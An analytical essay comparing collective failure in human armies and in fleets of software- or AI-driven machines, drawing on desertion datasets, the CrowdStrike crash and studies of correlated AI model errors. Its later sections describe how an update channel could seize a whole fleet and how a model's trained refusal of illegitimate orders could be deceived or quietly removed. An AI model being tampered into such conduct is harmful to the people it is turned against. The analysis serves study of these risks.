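Engineers can send an update to a few machines first and wait before sending it to the rest. If CrowdStrike had sent its file to 1% of the affected computers and paused for two hours, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. The company has since adopted staged releases for such files. No controlled trial has tested staged releases, but computers that never received the file did not crash, which is strong evidence that staging limits the damage from faults that appear quickly.

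Releasing an update in stages does little about a flaw that appears only under specific conditions. The F-22s' software would have passed any trial period in which no aircraft crossed the International Date Line. Staging also leaves most of the force on the old version for longer, with whatever faults the update was meant to fix.

A dormant flaw may not affect every machine at once if the machines are in different surroundings. If two of the F-22s had flown ahead, the other six could have stayed in Hawaii. This protection works only when the trigger is local, because an order from the capital or a false signal on a shared network can reach all the machines together.

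It is less clear that different contexts make AI agents behave differently enough to fail independently. Anthropic expects agents in the outside world to vary more than those in its experiments, because they will have different histories and run on different models. But Fadel and colleagues gave their agents different roles and opposing opinions, and the agents still converged. Three sets of instructions for preserving disagreement left more variety at the end of most runs, but mainly delayed its collapse by about one round. When Ganesh and colleagues repeated their tests with different random seeds, details of the results changed but the shared failures remained.

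The evidence on mixing models is divided. Chen found that three different models of similar quality were right an average of 2.7 percentage points more often than three answers from the best single model. The correlation between errors was 0.42 for the different models and 0.80 for the repeated answers. But when Chen combined three models of unequal quality, their majority vote scored an average of ten points below the best of the three on the harder test. Ganesh and colleagues found that mixed groups of agents still had the same kinds of shared failure.

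Tunctürk and colleagues found something similar when they had three models vote on chemical hazards. On substances with several hazard statements, the vote failed in one of 70 runs, while the weakest model failed in 30 and the best in none. The program that counts the votes can also fail, and adding models cannot make up for that. If the program failed 5% of the time, the vote would lose most of its advantage over the middle model.

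A force of separate machines does not always need a vote, though. It may be enough for some of them to keep working, as the Apple and Linux computers did in July 2024. Variety clearly helps against a fault in one supplier's code, but much less against situations that are hard for every model, which the studies of AI models suggest are common.

Machines also don't get hungry, earn wages, fear a court martial or have relatives in the crowd, which removes several of the causes that brought down human armies. But nobody has shown that this makes joint failure rarer overall, and machines share needs of their own, such as electricity, radio links, spare parts and the servers that send out updates. All of these depend on maintenance by people who expect to be paid. Most of the Afghan air force's Black Hawks were out of action within months after their mechanics went home.

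## Which kind of force is more likely to fail all at once?

The collapses in Kabul and Damascus and the computer crashes of July 2024 are well documented because they were large. Armies that held together and software updates that worked attracted much less attention. We can therefore use the famous cases to study how forces fail together, but not to estimate how often they do.

For armies, the best source of base rates is Project Mars, a dataset that the political scientist Jason Lyall built for his book *Divided Armies* (2020). It covers 229 belligerents in 252 conventional wars between 1800 and 2011, according to Our World in Data's *States involved in wars* (2023). Lyall says in EGAP's *Q&A with Members* that 134 research associates helped compile it from sources in 21 languages. Each of the dataset's 825 observations is one army in one war.

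According to Strange Matters' *Why Racists Lose Wars*, mass desertion in the dataset means that more than 10% of an army's whole force deserts, and mass defection means that more than 10% goes over to the other side.

Mass desertion is fairly common. In *ISSF Roundtable XII-11* (Reiter, Downes and colleagues, 2021), a scholarly debate about the book, Alexander Downes reports that 99 of the armies with the least ethnic inequality, or a little over a fifth, suffered mass desertion. His figures imply that this group contains about 475 of the 825 armies. The rate is higher in the more unequal groups, and Lawfare puts the predicted probability at 75% for armies with extreme inequality. The overall rate should therefore lie between 21% and 44%. Downes gives no matching count for defection, but reports that it also becomes more likely as inequality rises.

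### Leaving together, or just leaving?

An army can lose 10% of its soldiers to desertion without them leaving together. If each soldier independently had a 0.3% chance of deserting in any month, this would take about three years.

The war in Ukraine shows that mass desertion can be slow. *Punishments for desertion*, from the European Union's asylum agency (EUAA), cites a UN expert's estimate that more than 50,000 Russian soldiers have deserted since 2022, nearly 10% of the Russian force in Ukraine. *Russia has a desertion problem. Ukraine has a manpower crisis* (Aris, 2026) puts Ukrainian desertion at ten times the Russian level. The two figures can hardly both be right, because together they would imply that most of the Ukrainian army had left. But Ukrainian desertion has probably passed 10% too, and both armies were still fighting in July 2026.

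Even so, the base rates are evidence against full independence. If every soldier since 1800 had deserted independently at one common rate, large armies would all have lost almost the same share of their men. At a rate of 10%, nearly every army of 10,000 would have lost between 9% and 11%. Instead, a fifth of the least unequal armies passed the threshold and the rest did not. Soldiers in the same army must have shared something that affected their choices, even if it was only the length of the war.

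### What ethnic inequality does to an army

Lyall measures inequality by how the state treated each soldier's ethnic group before the war. A soldier scores 0 if the group had full membership of the political community, 0.5 if the state discriminated against it and 1 if the state violently repressed it. The army's score is the average. If half of an army's soldiers come from groups with full membership, 30% from groups that face discrimination and 20% from repressed groups, the army scores 0.35.

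The Central Asian khanate of Kokand scored 0.7 in its war with Russia in the 1860s. About 30% of its soldiers were Kirghiz, a people whom its ruler and his allies had massacred in 1853. Strange Matters reports that Kirghiz soldiers deserted and defected by the thousand. But Kokand does not count as a case of mass defection, because the Russian commander had a small army and would accept only about a thousand defectors.

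The desertion figures also understate how many soldiers wanted to leave. Lyall and Zhukov report that armies used blocking detachments, which threaten or shoot their own side's soldiers to keep them fighting, in 146 of the 825 observations. About a tenth of low-inequality armies used them, compared with half of those with extreme inequality. Some of the most unequal armies therefore lost soldiers to desertion even while using force to prevent it.

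The inequality score is a poor guide to how failure would be distributed within an army. An army scores 0.5 if every soldier belongs to a group facing discrimination, or if half are treated as equals and half come from a violently repressed people. Soldiers in the first army share a grievance that might lead them all to refuse, while the second army is much more likely to split in two.

Equality also does not guarantee that an army will hold. France's inequality score was only 0.04 in 1940, yet about two million French soldiers surrendered in six weeks.

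It is also hard to show that inequality causes the desertions. In Sudan, the Mahdist army's inequality score rose from 0.01 to 0.67 between two wars, and its soldiers began to desert in large numbers. But as Kristen Harkness points out in the roundtable, its opponent changed too. The Mahdists fought mainly Egyptian troops in the first war, but in the second they also faced 8,200 better-trained British soldiers.

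Project Mars provides almost no evidence about domestic repression. It covers wars with at least 500 battle deaths in which the sides met in direct battle, according to PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo. It does not include police forces or armies facing unarmed crowds. Its performance index deducts points for desertion, defection, blocking detachments and losing more soldiers than the enemy, but not for massacring civilians.

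### The two kinds of force compared

No such dataset exists for software-driven forces, because no large force of this kind has been through a war or an uprising. The table shows how certain we are of each entry.

| | Human force | Software-driven force |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | **Observed:** unpaid wages, lost allies, a ruler who seems to be losing, orders to shoot fellow citizens | **Inferred** from ordinary software: a bad update or an untested condition. **Inferred** from AI models: a task that is hard for every copy |
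| Share that fails | **Observed:** from about a tenth of soldiers or fewer (France, 1917) to almost all (Syria, 2024) | **Inferred:** every machine that meets the trigger, which may be a few or all |
| Speed | **Observed:** a day in Petrograd, two weeks in Syria, years for slow desertion | **Inferred:** from seconds to about an hour if the trigger arrives over a network |
| Warning signs | **Observed:** late pay, missing soldiers and earlier refusals, though these can last for years without a collapse | **Inferred:** possibly none, since a flaw can lie dormant for months |
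| Chance of partial failure | **Observed:** common, as in Libya, Yemen and Iraq | **Unknown:** depends on how many machines share a version and meet the trigger |
| Recovery | **Observed:** weeks in France, never for the Afghan army | **Inferred:** minutes if a remote repair works, days if someone has to visit each machine. **Unknown** under attack |
| Who controls the shared cause | **Observed:** paymasters, commanders and foreign allies, each in part | **Inferred:** the developer, whoever can send updates, and anyone who breaks into either |

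The last row matters most for a ruler. To turn a whole human army against the ruler, a plotter usually has to win over or mislead many officers, but turning a fleet might require only control of its update channel. A loyal engineer with the same access could repair the fleet much faster than any finance minister could restore an army's trust.

### Are human mistakes idiosyncratic?

Scharre's argument that human forces resist mass failure starts from the premise that people's mistakes "tend to be idiosyncratic". *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (Heller, 2023) presents a good deal of evidence against this. Heller, a professor of international law, is answering critics who think machines will never follow the laws of war as well as soldiers do. He argues that these critics idealise soldiers, and that real people make predictable errors, especially when they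 are tired, frightened or in a hurry.

In one experiment, operators of the Patriot air-defence system judged whether aircraft on their screens were hostile. The earlier a misleading clue appeared, the more likely they were to rely on it. In another study, naval air-defence officers worked through six simulated scenarios and showed several such biases. Experienced officers were as prone to them as trainees.

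These results show that people tend to err in the same direction, not that they all fail at once. In a study of police officers that Heller cites, anxious officers shot almost 20% of surrendering suspects, about twice the rate for calm officers. If 100 anxious officers each faced a different surrendering suspect, we would expect about 20 wrongful shootings instead of 10. That is terrible, but about 80 of the officers would still not shoot.

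A bias makes people fail together when something triggers it in many of them at once. Exhaustion can do this. In another study, 59% of severely sleep-deprived Norwegian cadets were willing to obey an order to shoot at people whom nobody had positively identified as combatants. An army that had marched for three days could contain thousands of soldiers in that condition. Shared information can also trigger a bias. If headquarters sends every battery the same wrong first report, all the crews will tend to keep believing it.

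Some of Heller's evidence supports Scharre. People differ widely in what they think a frightened or angry face looks like, so two soldiers who see the same mother may reach opposite conclusions about her intentions. Scharre's conclusion is also narrower than his premise, because it concerns thousands of soldiers making an identical mistake. Heller's article gives no reason to think that is likely among soldiers in different places with different information.

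The protection Scharre describes is weaker when people supervise machines. Heller reports that people tend to accept a computer's recommendation without looking for evidence against it. This tendency affects teams as well as individuals, and neither expertise nor a warning to check the computer's decisions prevents it.

### Do different soldiers stay loyal for different reasons?

Soldiers may differ in how readily they refuse orders, but this does little to stop them from refusing together. In Granovetter's model, a mix of bold and cautious soldiers even helps refusal spread.

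According to Project Mars, nearly all armies are ethnically mixed. Lyall reports in the roundtable that they have contained an average of five ethnic groups. He argues that state violence against a group strengthens the ties among its members, so they can more easily act together against their commanders. It also destroys trust between groups. In Kokand, units from the favoured Kipchak people refused to support Kirghiz and Tajik units in battle. The soldiers in such an army vary widely, but much of the variation is between groups whose members behave alike.

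Coercion can also suppress variety, as Lyall and Zhukov argue, but an army that relies on it depends on one threat. If the secret police collapsed, the reluctant soldiers in every unit would be free of that threat at once.

None of this refutes Scharre, but it counts against people who extend his argument from mistakes to loyalty.

### Does identical software behave identically?

A shared flaw causes harm only when something triggers it, as crossing the International Date Line did for the F-22s. Scharre compares two weapons that home in on radars. The HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a target that a person has chosen. The Harpy, a drone that destroys itself on impact, can spend more than two and a half hours searching a wide area.

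Suppose the HARM and the Harpy both mistake a certain civilian radar for a military one, and each comes within range of such a radar on average once every ten hours of flight (an invented rate). If an air force launched 100 of each, we would expect fewer than one HARM and about 22 Harpies to go astray. Whether a given Harpy failed would depend on where it flew, so once we knew about the flaw, one failure would not help us predict another.

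Machines running identical software therefore fail all at once only if they also share the trigger. A date or a software update can be a shared trigger, whereas a strange-looking radar on one hillside affects only the machines that encounter it.

Fadel and colleagues found that copies of one AI model can converge even when their inputs differ. A fleet of machines running the same model might therefore fail together in situations that an engineer would have counted as different.

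So Scharre is right that a shared flaw creates a danger with no close equivalent in human error. But if the trigger is widespread, the flaw is more likely to make a large share of the fleet fail than the whole fleet.

### Do soldiers refuse for better reasons than machines break down?

Even if human and automated forces had exactly the same failure distribution, they could still differ importantly in when they fail. Human armies tend to refuse orders when they are unpaid, when their ruler is losing, or when they are told to shoot their fellow citizens. A software fault may be unrelated to any of these conditions.

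Suppose a ruler faces 1,000 crises and orders a massacre in 100 of them. An army and a fleet each fail as a whole in 50 of the 1,000. The army mostly refuses criminal orders, so it stops 41 massacres and fails to carry out nine lawful orders. The fleet breaks down at random, so it stops five massacres and fails in 45 lawful operations, some of which were protecting people. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the public might prefer the army even if both fail equally often.

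Whether soldiers and police refuse a criminal order may depend more on how weak the ruler is than on how wrong the order is. In just over half of the 40 uprisings that Croissant and colleagues studied, the military abandoned or overthrew the ruler instead of crushing the protests. All 40 rulers were already in serious trouble because their police had lost control. At Józefów in 1942, the regime looked secure, and only 10–20% of the policemen refused or evaded an order that was at least as criminal. The two situations differ in too many ways for a clean comparison.

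A government's weakness is a poor guide to whether its forces should refuse its orders. A decent government can run out of money as easily as a cruel one, and the Afghan army's collapse left many civilians at the mercy of the Taliban.

Soldiers may also sympathise only with their own group. Strange Matters describes how the Austro-Hungarian army's discipline broke down as it retreated through Galicia in 1914, while its soldiers hanged Ruthenian civilians whom the state suspected of favouring Russia. The army was failing its ruler and the public at the same time. A ruler who knows which groups soldiers sympathise with can often find some soldiers who have no sympathy for the victims.

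AI models trained to refuse unlawful orders challenge this argument. Anthropic says it wants its general-access Claude models to refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately. If a military model had a similar disposition and it held up in practice, its refusal would depend on the order itself, not on whether the ruler was broke or losing. The model might therefore refuse in the same conditions where the policemen at Józefów obeyed. The people in the square need the whole force to refuse, and every copy of the model probably would.

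Nobody has shown that such training would still work in armed machines. Someone could also deceive the machines by labelling a peaceful crowd as an armed attack, and a lie that fools one copy of a model will probably fool the rest. Commanders lie to soldiers too, but some soldiers will have a sister in the crowd who can phone and tell them the truth.

Human and machine forces still differ in where their reluctance comes from. Nobody has to design a soldier's hunger, fear of prison or love for a sister, and a ruler has to work to overcome them, as China's leaders did for two weeks before the killings in Beijing in 1989. A machine refuses criminal orders only if its makers design it to and everyone who later controls it leaves that refusal in place. Removing the refusal might also take weeks, but it could happen out of sight, and one update could then change the whole fleet.

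### Three forces of 100 units

We compare a divided human army, an indoctrinated one and a fleet of machines running one model. A unit fails, by the ruler's standard, if it does not carry out its orders in a crisis. Each unit is a battalion, or a group of machines that replaces one.

| Force | Assumption | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| All three | Each unit has a 5% chance of failing | Invented, and equal so that only the pattern differs |
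| Divided army | Five ethnic groups of 20 battalions | Lyall's average number of groups, with invented sizes |
| Divided army | Each group separately has a 3% chance of refusing as a body | Invented, but whole formations left in Libya and Yemen |
| Divided army | A 0.5% chance that every battalion refuses, for example because the treasury is empty | Invented, but Syria came close |
| Divided army | Each battalion has a 1.6% chance of refusing for its own reasons | Set to bring the total to 5% |
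| Indoctrinated army | All battalions face the same pressure and have similar breaking points | The model of the uniform army used earlier, with the average breaking point lowered to 1.7 to give 5% |
| Fleet | A 3% chance that a fault reaches every unit | Invented, but the CrowdStrike update shows how it could happen |
| Fleet | A 5% chance of a crisis that triggers a flaw in each unit with a probability of 30% | Invented, but flaws often need a local trigger |
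| Fleet | In all other crises, each unit has a 0.5% chance of breaking down | Set to bring the total to 5% |

These assumptions give the following distributions:

| Force | Correlation | 0–9 fail | 10–49 fail | 50–89 fail | 90–100 fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divided army | 0.21 (average) | 85% | 14% | 0.03% | 0.5% |
| Indoctrinated army | 0.71 | 92% | 4% | 2.3% | 2.2% |
| Fleet on one model | 0.67 | 92% | 5% | practically never | 3% |

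On these assumptions, the fleet is the most likely to fail almost completely, and the divided army is the most likely to fail partially. But the indoctrinated army is the riskiest for a ruler who needs half of the force. It loses at least half of its battalions in 4.5% of crises, compared with 3% for the fleet and about 0.5% for the divided army.

The ranking depends heavily on the 3% chance of a fault that reaches every machine, and nobody has measured that chance for any armed force. If staged updates and separate control systems cut it to 0.3%, the fleet would be less likely than the divided army to fail completely. If a hostile state had already broken into the update channel, 3% could be far too low.

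The table also averages over all kinds of crises. Suppose the fleet's makers have trained it to refuse massacres, and the training holds in nine out of ten crises in which someone orders one. All 100 units would then refuse in about 90% of those crises, and nearly all would shoot in the other 10%. Neither human army in the table would refuse as a whole nearly that often. But the training would have to hold at that rate even when counting crises in which someone had tampered with the model first, and a ruler planning a massacre has more reason to tamper than anyone else.
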